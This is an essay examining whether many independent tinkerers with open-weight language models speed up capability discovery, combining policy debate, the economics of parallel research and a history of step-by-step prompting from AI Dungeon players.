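# Does the number of independent tinkerers speed up capability discovery in machine learning?

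## The question and the terms it uses

The behaviour of a large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that its developer sets by training. Some developers keep the weights private and sell the use of the model. Others, including Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish weights that anyone can download, run and modify. A model released this way has open weights. Each release gives new material to independent tinkerers, who experiment with models on their own initiative, outside the organisation that trained them. There are thousands of these tinkerers, and they may be hobbyists, students, academics or small firms. People who follow the field disagree about whether having so many of them brings new capabilities sooner, or whether they mostly repeat the work of one another and the large laboratories.

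### The dispute

A Google researcher made the case that more tinkerers speed up discovery in an internal memo in spring 2023, a few weeks after the weights of Meta's model LLaMA had leaked online. The researcher warned that outsiders were overtaking the company. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the memo in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, adding that it was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it.

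The researcher's argument starts from a fall in the resources needed to adapt a language model, from those of a major research organisation to "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop". Institutions all over the world could then search "in a breadth-first way", trying many approaches at once, while a single laboratory can follow only a few. People could also build on each other's results, for example by taking a model that somebody else had trained to follow instructions and training it further for dialogue or tool use.

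Open models have not eclipsed OpenAI's, although the researcher expected them to. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, from July 2026, Nathan Lambert, who has built open models, ranked the developers and gave the first two places to Anthropic and OpenAI, which keep their best weights private. The open model in third place came from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that trains very large models, not from people with laptops. Outsiders could still speed up capability discovery without building the best models themselves, if the laboratories pick up what the outsiders find.

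People who doubt that outsiders matter much point to compute, the processors and processor time used in training. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, examined how open weights affect competition and research. NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, and Research* concluded that they are "unlikely to substantially impact the advanced foundation model industry", given the limits on access to compute and other resources. (A foundation model is a large general model on which others build.) Meta expected to own 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors by the end of that year, while leading universities had hundreds. The agency still expected open weights to let more kinds of people try out algorithmic ideas, check one another's results and make models cheaper to run. But it thought the net benefit to research might be limited, because research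 also needs compute, training data and the records of user behaviour that companies with closed models collect.

The essayist Scott Alexander went further in August 2026, in a footnote to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He recalled objecting to OpenAI's 2016 plan to be open, when he and others pictured AI as a set of algorithms that could leak. If that picture had been right, anyone with an open-weight model could have been a frontier laboratory. Instead, he wrote, people "can use it but not improve upon it". This is too strong if taken literally, since people do improve open-weight models by training them further. He probably means that they cannot surpass the best existing model.

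Alexander also observed that closed models have stayed about six months ahead of open ones for several years; Interconnects put the gap at three to five months after Moonshot's release. Neither figure is strong evidence about the speed of discovery, because the gap would stay the same if outsiders' findings sped up open and closed developers equally.

Some people doubt even the direction of the effect. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", and Lambert agrees with him. The argument is that strong free models reduce closed laboratories' profits and valuations, which leaves less money for the next model. (Lambert also thinks that open weights speed up the spread of AI through the economy, and he welcomes both effects.) This argument about funding could be right even if tinkerers were finding a new technique every week. In that case, a release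 would speed up frontier progress through new techniques while slowing it through reduced funding.

The best-known recent statement on open weights barely addresses whether more independent tinkerers speed up capability discovery. On 24 July 2026, a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft called on US policymakers to promote open-weight models (Fortune, 2026), and more than 270 companies and organisations eventually signed its letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). The signatories base their case on wider access, stronger competition and customers' control over their own data and models. They also say that competition spurs innovation and that a broad community of researchers can improve open models over time, but they do not claim that the most capable models will arrive sooner.

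Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which did not sign, replied three days later in a statement for the company. He agreed about access and control, and about competition "at least for some use cases", and he called open weights without dangerous capabilities a public good. He concluded from the scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the compute used to train it, that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips.

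### Weights, training and access

Training happens in stages that differ greatly in cost. The first, pretraining, produces a base model. The developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text or images through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of processors, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

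Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller dataset, such as medical notes or worked solutions to maths problems, which changes the model's weights. Prompting changes only the text that goes into the model, not the weights. For instance, a user might place a few solved examples before the question.

The experiments an outsider can run depend on their access to the model. Many companies offer their models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send text to the company's servers and receive the output, while the weights stay with the company. API access is enough for any experiment with prompts, and some companies also sell fine-tuning through the API. Someone who downloads open weights can also inspect the model's internal workings, train it by any method, or combine its weights with those of another model, and the developer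 cannot take the copy back.

A release of weights usually includes neither the training data nor the training code, so it does little by itself to help a rival pretrain a better model. If a release speeds up discovery, it does so mainly through the experiments that people then run. A cheap API can also attract thousands of experimenters to a closed model.

Most claims of discovery rest on a benchmark, a standardised set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A higher score does not always reflect a real gain. If the test questions were in the model's training data, a problem known as contamination, the score partly measures memorisation.

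### What one trial costs

How far a shortage of compute holds outsiders back depends on what they are looking for.

Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, for example with a better prompt. Such abilities take the least effort to look for, because one trial consists of writing a prompt and reading the answer, which takes minutes and needs only API access.

Techniques applied after pretraining cost more to try. They include recipes for fine-tuning, methods for choosing among candidate answers, and agent programs, which call a model repeatedly and let it use tools. A trial takes hours to days on a few processors. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed published techniques and found that fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, and in some cases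 less than 0.01%. They cited an estimate of $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. At that price, 1% is $500,000 and 0.01% is $5,000. Small models are cheaper still, and the Google researcher reported fine-tuning runs at about $100.

To compare the benefits, Davidson and colleagues used a measure that they call the compute-equivalent gain. Take a model trained with an amount of compute C and measure its performance with the technique. Then estimate C′, the compute that a model without the technique would need to perform as well. The gain is C′/C, so a gain of 5 means that the technique did as much on that benchmark as five times the training compute. Some of their estimates, for models of the early 2020s:

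| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use, relative to before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Showing the model a few solved examples | over 26 on one language benchmark, lower on others | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
| Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, maths and questions about time | about 0.1% | unchanged |
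| An agent program that lets the model split up a task and learn from its mistakes | over 10 on a programming benchmark | none | about 80 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science and maths text | about 5 on science and engineering, over 67 on maths | about 10% | unchanged |

These numbers are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, relied on results from other papers, and had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains are also often narrow. Learning to use a calculator doesn't make a model better at everything, whereas five times the training compute generally would. But the table shows why the compute argument is weak for this kind of work, because someone who could never have paid for the pretraining can still find a technique that yields as much gain as multiplying the pretraining compute several times.

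The argument has more force for pretraining methods, which are changes to the model's architecture, training algorithm or data mix. A tinkerer can train a tiny model on one machine and see whether a change helps. Transfer to scale is the question of whether the change still helps in a model thousands of times larger, and few organisations can afford the training run needed to answer it.

Ideas do move from academic research into company models, however. Interconnects traces one example, Gated Delta Networks, which replaces part of the mechanism a model uses to relate the words of a text to one another and needs less compute. The design appeared in late 2024, and Lambert credits academics with much of the progress on such architectures. By mid-2026 Moonshot was using a close relative of it in Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. The company reported that its architectural changes, together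 with better data and training recipes, made the new model about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor at turning compute into performance. It is unclear how much of that gain came from this one idea. Researchers do not need released weights for such work, because they can test a new architecture by training a small model from scratch.

### Activity, findings and lead time

Much of the evidence that people offer for the value of having many tinkerers is a count of activity, such as models uploaded, downloads or people taking part. For example, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that the numbers of open-weight models and their creators have both grown faster since 2023 than the numbers of closed models and their creators. This shows that many people are at work, but they could all be doing the same thing.

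Counting distinct findings is better, though it takes judgement. The Google memo ends with a timeline of what outsiders did in the weeks after the LLaMA leak, and five of its entries (Alpaca, Vicuna, GPT4All, Koala and Open Assistant) are models that various groups had fine-tuned to follow instructions or hold a conversation. These five releases could count as anything from one to five findings, depending on how much weight one gives to the differences in their training data. Some repetition is useful, since a second group that gets the same result has checked the first, but effort beyond that is duplication.

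Neither count shows whether anything was discovered sooner. That requires the lead time, which is how much earlier the field had a technique than it would have had without the person who found it. Suppose a student publishes a method in June and a laboratory, working separately, would have published it in July. The student's lead time is one month, regardless of how clever the method is or how many people go on to use it. A single finding with a lead time of two years might advance the field far more than a thousand findings with lead times of a few days.

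Lead time for one person can also differ widely from lead time for outsiders as a group. If ten hobbyists find the same trick in the same week, and no laboratory would have looked for it for another year, each hobbyist makes little difference alone, but together they bring the discovery forward by a year. Two or three of them would probably have been enough. How the gain grows with the number of searchers is a question for the economics of parallel research.

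Knowing the lead time would settle the dispute, but it is the hardest quantity to observe because one of the two discoveries whose dates it compares never happens. Once the student's method is public, the laboratory reads about it and drops or redirects its own project, so no one learns when the laboratory would have found the method itself. The laboratory may also have had the method for months without telling anyone, in which case the student made it available sooner to the public but not to the laboratory. Outsiders can seldom check this, since, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, little is publicly known about how most advanced models are developed. People who study the dangers of open weights face the same difficulty with "marginal risk", the risk that a release adds to what would have existed anyway.

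What one can do is take techniques one at a time and collect the facts that narrow the estimate. Five questions do most of the work:

1. Who found the technique? An employee of a large laboratory who posts an idea in the evening is a different case from a student with no such colleagues.
2. What access did the finder need? If an API was enough, the discovery is no evidence for releasing weights, though it may still be evidence for numbers.
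3. How many others found or tried the same thing? Multiple discovery, the same finding by people working independently, suggests that any one of them was dispensable.
4. How much sooner did the field have it as a result? The date of the next independent discovery is the best clue. Where there was none, the estimate has to rest on what others were working on at the time, and may be little better than a guess.
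5. Did the gain hold when someone retested it, on fresh questions, on larger models, or against a baseline that had received equal care? If it vanished, the lead time is of no interest, because the field got nothing early.

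## What economics says about many searchers

Economists began to study parallel research because the US Air Force sometimes paid for several rival designs of the same plane. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, wanted to know when this was worth the money. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, concluded that parallel projects made most sense when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, when nobody could tell which design was best, and when a prototype cost little compared with the finished system.

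Much work on prompts and fine-tuning meets these conditions, since trials are cheap and nobody knows in advance which will help. But the Air Force could pick designs that differed from one another, whereas tinkerers each decide what to try. The value of having thousands of tinkerers depends on how much one more attempt adds and how different the attempts are when nobody assigns them.

### Buying time with parallel work

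Nelson later illustrated his argument with an imaginary fighter aircraft, an example Scherer (2011) retells in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. Building and testing a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The design has a 40% chance of turning out well. If it does, finishing it costs another $50 million and takes another 20 months. Otherwise, finishing it costs $100 million and takes 50 months.

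With a single prototype, the expected cost in millions of dollars is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = 90. With two at once, the Air Force pays for a second prototype, but the chance that both designs are poor is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The expected cost is then 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = 88, so the second prototype saves $2 million, and the plane arrives seven months sooner. From the third prototype on, each one costs more than it saves, so the only reason to add it is to get the plane sooner. If each month of delay costs the Air Force $1 million, three prototypes are best.

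| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Five at once | $103.9 million | 42.3 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

The last row reflects Scherer's objection that Nelson had compared parallel work only with a single attempt. The Air Force could also build one prototype, test it, and start another only if the first was poor, which would be cheaper but slower than any of the parallel plans. Which plan is best depends on what success is worth. If the finished plane would bring large benefits every year, avoiding delay justifies the extra cost of parallel work.

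*Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (Scherer, 1966) considers problems with many possible approaches, each with a low chance of success. These problems are closer to machine learning than a choice between two aircraft is. In a later calculation, Scherer supposed that each attempt costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success, and that a success brings in $25,000 a year. If all the attempts must happen in the first year, the most profitable number is 108, which gives a 66% chance of success. If a second round can follow when the first fails, the best plan allows up to 174 attempts in total and gives an 83% chance. The second round raises profits substantially, but a third and fourth add little.

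These calculations leave out learning. As Scherer points out, the case for making attempts one at a time gets stronger when people can learn something from a failure about what to try next. A laboratory can organize its work that way. Tinkerers can learn from one another's failures only if someone reports them, and people probably don't post about prompts that did nothing.

### What one more attempt adds

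If each of n independent attempts has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of discovery and 300 give 95%, so going from 300 to 3,000 adds at most five percentage points. If each attempt has a 0.01% chance, 300 attempts give a 3% chance of discovery and 3,000 give 26%. Having a very large number of searchers therefore helps mainly with hard discoveries.

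The same formula estimates the lead time. Suppose each searcher has a 0.1% chance of finding a technique in any given week. Ten searchers will take about 100 weeks on average, a hundred will take between ten and eleven weeks, and a thousand will take less than two. The first tenfold increase brings the discovery forward by about 90 weeks and the second by about nine.

Techniques vary in how much they help, rather than simply working or failing, and people mostly want the best one. If the quality of attempts follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), the best of 10 independent attempts is on average 1.54 standard deviations better than a typical attempt. The figure rises to 2.51 for 100 attempts and 3.24 for 1,000, so each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

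These figures hold only if the attempts are independent. If any two attempts have a correlation of r, the expected best is multiplied by √(1 − r), because all the attempts share part of their quality and more attempts can't improve the shared part. Attempts can be correlated, for instance, because everyone is fine-tuning the same base model on similar data.

| Number of attempts | Expected best, independent | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
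| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.03 |

A thousand attempts with a correlation of 0.9 are worth about as much as four independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to between 50 and 60 independent ones. The correlation matters more than the number of people, but nobody has measured it for people who experiment with language models.

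The bell curve may also be the wrong shape. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) proves that after K independent draws, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about 1/K, whatever distribution the draws come from. The distribution determines how far the record moves when someone beats it. If very good results become rare quickly, as in an exponential distribution, the best grows only with the logarithm of K. In a Pareto distribution, which has a heavier tail, the chance of a result better than x falls as x^−β, and the best grows as K^(1/β). With β equal to 2, every tenfold increase in attempts makes the best result about 3.2 times as good.

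Payoffs from ordinary innovation are very uneven. Scherer reports that the most profitable tenth of innovations earned 48% to 93% of the profits in the samples he and others examined. He models the payoffs with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the payoff follows a bell curve. One standard deviation in his model multiplies the payoff by ten, so the best of 10, 100 and 1,000 independent attempts is typically about 35, 320 and 1,700 times the median payoff. If machine-learning techniques are like that, large numbers of searchers are much more valuable than they would be if the payoffs themselves followed a bell curve. It is hard to know whether they are, because Davidson and colleagues' estimates of compute-equivalent gains cover only techniques that worked, and mostly ones that became famous.

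Jones gives another reason to think searchers won't run out of things to try. New ideas are often combinations of old ones, and N ingredients make 2^N possible recipes. Twenty training and prompting techniques, each either used or left out, make more than a million combinations. A thousand people who each tested ten combinations would cover about 1% of them. But most combinations may be worthless. The economist George Akerlof reportedly raised this possibility, with chicken ice cream as his example, when Paul Romer presented this sort of arithmetic at a seminar.

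### How much uncoordinated people overlap

Suppose that there are M approaches to a problem and that each of n people picks one at random, without knowing what the others have picked. The chance that nobody picks a particular approach is (1 − 1/M)^n, so the expected number of approaches that somebody tries is

M × [1 − (1 − 1/M)^n]

If a hundred people each choose independently and at random among a hundred approaches, they cover about 63 of them, and about 37 people repeat what someone else is doing. Three hundred people would cover about 95 of the approaches.

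Real people don't choose at random, because they read the same forums and papers. Suppose half of them pick among five fashionable approaches and the rest pick at random among the other 95. Then a hundred people cover about 44 approaches, and 300 cover only about 81. If the good idea is one of the unfashionable ones, a hundred people are more likely to miss it than to find it.

A manager who gave each person a different approach would need 63 people to cover 63 approaches and 95 people to cover 95. Coordination therefore helps a lot when people outnumber approaches, but very little when there are more approaches than people. For example, a hundred people choosing at random among a thousand approaches cover 95, compared with 100 if they coordinated perfectly.

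Scherer added payoffs to a simulation of this kind. He treated choosing a research project as throwing a dart at a board of 100 cells, each with a hidden log-normal payoff, and counted repeat hits on a cell as worth nothing. When he threw 100 darts, about 36 hit a cell that another dart had already hit, much as the formula predicts. The average cell paid about $7,000, but the best cell on each board averaged about $335,000, almost half the value of a typical board.

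Whether the duplication mattered depended on the price of a dart. At $4,000 a throw, it was worth making at least 100 throws, although someone with perfect aim would have stopped at 29. At $8,000 a throw, the most profitable number was about 20, close to the 19 that perfect aim would call for. Scherer warns that his results at high prices are erratic because they depend heavily on hitting one or two cells. When attempts are cheap, it can make sense to have far more of them than a well-informed planner would order, because blind searchers need the extra throws to reach cells they would otherwise miss. In machine learning, an attempt is cheap if it only involves writing a prompt, but expensive if it requires a large training run.

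Gabrovski (2017), in *Simultaneous Innovation and Economic Growth*, modelled a whole economy in which firms choose projects at random because they can't see what their rivals are working on. Fitted to economic data, the model implied that firms leave about 34% of possible projects untried and that 39% of innovations are duplicates. The coverage formula gives the same shares when there are slightly more firms than projects. These shares depend heavily on the assumption of random choice, so they illustrate how harmful a lack of coordination could be but don't measure it. Gabrovski also examined US patents granted between 1976 and 2006 and found that when the relevant number of applications rose by 1%, a firm's chance of getting its patent fell by 0.88%, which is consistent with firms crowding onto the same ideas.

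People have often made the same discovery independently. Alexander Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, filed for patents on the telephone within two hours of each other. The sociologist Robert Merton called such cases "multiples". Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, explain them by the fact that much of the knowledge researchers start from is public. People who know the same facts see the same problems and the same ways to attack them. Dasgupta and Maskin also quote a history of the transistor, according to which about 25 organisations could have built one by the end of 1947 just from learning that it was possible.

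Multiple independent discoveries of the same technique are a rough measure of how crowded a search is. When a hundred people choose at random among a hundred approaches, about 42% of the approaches that anyone tries have at least two people working on them. With 300 people, the share is 84%. If most techniques in an area turn out to have several independent discoverers, the area probably had more searchers than necessary. This measure tends to underestimate crowding, because people stop working on an idea once somebody else has published it and, as Dasgupta and Maskin note, historians seldom record those who tried the same thing and failed.

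### Why competitors choose similar projects

Dasgupta and Maskin argue that society usually does better with several approaches to an important problem than with one, because nobody knows how a project will turn out, and that it should accept some duplicated successes as a result. But they think competition makes the approaches too similar.

In the main model, two research teams each choose a project, and the more similar the projects are, the more correlated their results. Society benefits only from the better result, and the team that produces it gets the whole reward, as with a patent or the credit scientists give to whoever was first.

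A simple example with made-up numbers shows how this leads to crowding. Approach A has a 40% chance of working, and approach B has an independent 20% chance. If both teams choose A, they succeed or fail together, so the field has a 40% chance of a solution and each team can expect half of that, or 0.20 of the prize. If one team moves to B, the field's chance rises to 52%, but that team's expected share falls to 0.16 while the other team's rises to 0.36. Both teams therefore stay with A.

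Dasgupta and Maskin prove the general version for a broad class of cases and conclude that academics "work on projects which are far too similar". They also find that winner-take-all rewards push teams towards projects that are too risky and too expensive, so they leave open whether competition produces too much research overall. Their proofs cover two teams that each choose once, at the same time. Crowding might be worse among thousands of searchers who can change course every week, because everyone can see which approaches are popular. It might also be milder, because a newcomer to a crowded approach has only a tiny chance of being first.

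Tinkerers' motives also matter. Those after citations, followers or a job offer are in much the same position as the two teams. Others just need something to work. The economist Eric von Hippel has argued for decades that users of a product, not only its manufacturers, are an important source of innovation. Users know their own needs in detail, and explaining those needs to a manufacturer is slow and expensive, so some of them build a solution themselves. They gain from using it even if nobody buys it or somebody else has solved the same problem.

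If that describes many tinkerers, there is reason to expect variety in what they try. Someone who wants a model to write legal Portuguese, or to run on an old laptop, will try things that a laboratory has no reason to try, and won't give up just because a rival got there first. But a solution to an unusual need may be of no use to others. Many tinkerers also share the same needs, such as a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), and von Hippel's argument gives no reason to expect them to try different things. Economists have some field evidence, from biologists' work with engineered mice and gene sequences, on how access affects the variety of research.

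### When everyone sees the early results

Tinkerers typically post their results within days, which should reduce duplication and lets people build on one another's work. But it can also make them all converge on the same approach too soon.

Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, simulated scientists who learn from their own trials and from colleagues' results. In some conditions, the community was more reliable at finding the truth when its members knew less about each other's experiments. Suppose the better of two methods does badly in its first few trials by chance. If everyone hears about those trials, everyone may drop the method, and then nobody produces the data that would correct the mistake. If results spread slowly, some people keep using the method long enough to find out that it is better. Zollman also found that the more reliable communities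 were slower.

David Lazer and Allan Friedman, in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007), reached a similar result for a different task. They simulated people looking for good solutions to a complicated problem in which small changes can lead to a dead end. Each person could copy a more successful neighbour. When everyone was closely connected, the group improved quickly but soon settled on one decent solution and stopped exploring. Groups with slower communication did worse at first but found better solutions in the end.

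Later simulations have shown that the benefit of poor communication depends on the model's settings and that more communication is better under many of them, so the earlier results don't imply that tinkerers should keep their findings to themselves. The harm also comes from people abandoning alternatives, which they don't have to do when they hear about a promising result. Still, the simulations show how a large, well-connected crowd can have less variety than its size suggests. Contest organisers have also tested the effect of communication on real people by varying whether contestants can see one another's interim solutions.

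Fast communication can shorten or lengthen the lead time. It gets the first popular method to everybody within days, which helps if that method is the right one. But if the method is merely good, a thousand people may spend the next month making small improvements to it instead of looking for a better one.

### From researchers to research output

Economists who study growth usually summarise all this overlap in one number. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, use an equation of the form

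new ideas per year = δ × R^λ × A^φ

Here A is the stock of existing ideas, R is the amount of research, and δ sets overall productivity. The exponent φ captures whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. The exponent λ is the one that bears on the number of searchers. If λ is 1, doubling the amount of research doubles the number of new ideas. If λ is less than 1, the gain is smaller because researchers get in each other's way, which Jones and Williams call the "stepping on toes" effect. They include both accidental duplication, as when two people find the same improvement to an inkjet printer, and deliberate races for a patent.

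Jones and Williams measure R as spending on research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a similar equation with the number of researchers, which is closer to the question about tinkerers. The effect of λ is easy to work out:

| λ | Output from twice as many researchers | Output from ten times as many |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.75 | 1.68 times | 5.6 times |
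| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 3.2 times |
| 0.2 | 1.15 times | 1.6 times |

If reaching a capability takes a fixed amount of progress, we can convert these figures into lead times. Suppose the existing researchers would need a year. With λ at 0.5, twice as many researchers would need eight and a half months. With λ at 0.2, ten times as many would still need about seven and a half months.

Nobody knows λ well. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses 3/4 but explains why λ is hard to estimate. When research becomes less productive as it expands, the cause may be that more people are duplicating one another's work or that the easy discoveries are gone, and the two usually happen together. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) cites a meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves (2020) that found an average of only about 0.2, which means research effort is quite hard to parallelise. Estimates tended to be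 higher in studies that measured research by labour rather than money.

The evidence for software is no firmer. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI might automate the economy, relies on estimates that combine λ with the rate at which further improvements get harder, because these are more reliable than estimates of λ alone. Its software calculations use 0.4 for λ in one place and 0.14 in another.

λ may not be constant. In the example with a hundred approaches, going from 10 people to 20 almost doubles the number of approaches they cover, which corresponds to a λ of 0.93. Going from 100 to 200 corresponds to 0.45, and going from 300 to 600 to 0.07, so λ falls as more people join. If so, the first people to try things with a new problem or a newly released model would add discoveries almost in proportion to their number, while those who arrive after the crowd would add very little. National statistics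 average over all of this, so they are a poor guide to any particular week on a machine-learning forum. The equation also leaves out compute as a separate input, although compute limits discovery too.

### One laboratory or many searchers

The number of separate searchers may not matter, since a single organisation can also try many approaches and can stop its staff from repeating each other. *The Invariance of Market Innovation to the Number of Firms* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1987) sets out conditions in which the number makes no difference.

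Suppose firms compete on price to sell the same product, and a successful project cuts the cost of making it. If two firms succeed, competition between them eliminates their profits, so a success pays only if it is the only one. Let p be a project's chance of success, V the profit from being the only one to succeed, and K the total number of projects in the industry. The last project is worth p × (1 − p)^(K−1) × V, because it has to succeed while all the others fail. Firms keep adding projects until that value falls below the cost of a project. With a 10% chance of success, a profit of $100,000 and a cost of $4,000, the ninth project is worth about $4,300 and the tenth about $3,900, so the industry runs nine. The total is the same whether nine firms run one project each or three firms run three each.

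The result needs strong assumptions. All projects must have the same cost and the same independent chance of success, each firm must be able to run as many as it likes, and the supply of ideas must be so large that no two firms ever pick the same one. The reward must also vanish when a second firm succeeds. Farrell, Gilbert and Katz (2002), in *Market Structure, Organizational Structure, and R&D Diversity*, show that the number of firms matters without this last condition. In one of their examples, firms compete by choosing how much to produce, and a success has some value even if a rival also succeeds. The total number of projects rises as the number of firms increases to four, then falls as more firms are added. Iidaka (2000), in *A Note on the 'Invariance of Market Innovation to the Number of Firms'*, also disputes that the strongest version of the result holds widely.

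Tinkerers fit the assumptions badly because many of them experiment for fun or for their own use, so they don't stop when the expected profit is too low. But by the same reasoning, firms may respond to tinkerers by running fewer projects, which could cancel any gain in speed. Suppose that outsiders take on four of the nine projects in the example and would publish any success, which would destroy the prize for everyone else. The firms would then run only five, and the discovery would come no sooner. Similarly, a laboratory that expects the open community to work out a technique for free may assign its own staff to something else. Tinkerers would still contribute in that case, but the benefit would be in the laboratory's other work.

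Coordination has its own drawback, because an organisation has to decide which ideas to try. Farrell and colleagues describe a firm in which several reviewers consider a project in turn, and any of them can reject it. If each reviewer approves 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, three in a row let through 51% of the good projects and less than 3% of the bad. This filter works very well when each project is expensive, but it rejects about half of the good ideas. That hardly matters if ideas are plentiful, but if one of the rejected ideas was the only route to an important technique, the firm will miss it. A tinkerer needs nobody's approval, and is more useful to the field when trying ideas that sound bad to experts than ideas they already like.

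Reviewers and managers who share a view of the field also make their projects more alike. Scherer warns that an organisation running many parallel projects may favour certain broad approaches, which increases the overlap. A laboratory with 100 people and a correlation of 0.5 between their attempts has an expected best of 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. A thousand outsiders would have a higher expected best if the correlation between their attempts were 0.5 or lower, but a lower one if it were 0.9.

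Skill can offset numbers, however. If the average attempt inside a laboratory is one standard deviation better than the average attempt outside, the best of ten independent attempts inside is expected to be 2.54 standard deviations above the outside average, about the same as the best of a hundred outside. Experienced staff, private data and better tools could easily produce an advantage that large in pretraining, but it is less obvious that they would for prompts.

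RAND advised the Air Force to run projects in parallel during the early, cheap stages and then pay for full development of the best. Tinkerers and laboratories could divide the work in a similar way, with thousands of people trying ideas that are cheap to test and a few companies testing the promising ones on large models. The Air Force, however, could compare prototypes in test flights. A laboratory that wants to use outsiders' ideas has to pick the few real gains out of thousands of posts, most of which report a higher score on some benchmark.

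## Step-by-step prompting, 2020 to 2022

In July 2020, people playing AI Dungeon described step-by-step prompting in forum posts, without reporting any benchmark scores. AI Dungeon is a text adventure in which the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. By February 2020, when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-2, the game had attracted more than a million players. By the summer, paying players could switch to Dragon, an adapted version of the much larger GPT-3.

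GPT-3 was bad at arithmetic. OpenAI had reported in the paper introducing it that it got most multiplication problems wrong. But players found that they could get the right answer from it by putting the problem into the story and having a character work through it one step at a time.

### What the players found

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern was experimenting with GPT-3 at the time and publicised the trick on a web page about the model. Gwern (2021), in *NN Inner Monologue*, dates the discovery to July 2020 and credits both the players and early users of OpenAI's API. The journalist Alex Reisner (2026), in his Atlantic article *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI "Reasoning"*, traces it to 4chan, an anonymous message board. According to a summary of that article, Lara Translate's *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, the players asked a character to solve a maths problem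 and explain the steps, and it gave the right solution while staying in role. One player remarked that it made sense to talk to the model like a person, since it was based on human language.

Other early users found variants. One showed GPT-3 a few examples in which the answerer writes a thought in parentheses before replying, and the model then did the same for new questions. Another broke equations, logic problems and programming tasks into smaller steps, and had GPT-3 simulate several people correcting one another. Someone who got the model to count the ones in a string of digits said the idea came from an AI Dungeon example, so these discoveries were not all independent.

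The trick also failed often. When one player tried to teach characters to balance parentheses, the model would write that Bob had put the correct answer on the blackboard, without giving the answer itself.

Zachary Robertson, a young computer enthusiast, described a more systematic attempt in *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (2020). He used AI Dungeon to add up a list of numbers. He first asked GPT-3 how to split up the task, then ran two copies of the game, one to pick out the next number and one to keep the running total. This worked with two retries, although the model struggled with larger sums. Robertson called the idea unoriginal. His slides for a talk that September, *GPT3* (2020), include breaking questions up as one of several prompting methods.

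His readers saw the weaknesses of this kind of evidence. One of them pasted the opening question into the game and got a muddled reply. Robertson answered that nobody was likely to get his exact results, and that he had almost quit several times while looking for the right prompts. Another reader warned that in the most impressive transcripts, a human would tend to have done much of the work inside the prompt, where it was hard to see. AI Dungeon also let players discard a bad reply with one click, and the saved transcript didn't show the discarded reply.

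### Why writing out the steps helps

A language model writes one word or piece of a word at a time, and does a limited amount of computation for each. If it starts with the answer to a long multiplication, it has to finish the whole calculation before it writes the first digit. Writing out the steps lets it read earlier results back, so the text serves as working memory. Gwern suspects that models like GPT-3 did not do this unprompted because people seldom show their working in the kind of text the models learned to imitate.

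Gwern also calculates that if a problem takes n steps, and the model gets each one right with probability P, it gets the whole problem right with probability P^n. With five steps, 90% reliability per step gives 0.9^5, or about 59%, while 99% gives about 95%. Splitting a problem into easier pieces raises P, and a small rise in P has a large effect when there are many steps.

This toy model implies that step-by-step prompting should do little for one-step problems or for weak models. If writing out the steps raises a weak model's reliability from 40% to 60% per step, its success on five-step problems rises only from 1% to 8%. Later experiments found both patterns.

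### Earlier and later versions of the idea

Academics had worked on written reasoning before GPT-3 existed. Ling and colleagues (2017) trained a model from scratch to write out its reasoning in ordinary language before answering. The players' contribution was narrower but new. They found that an existing model could do this without being trained for it, if someone asked in the right way.

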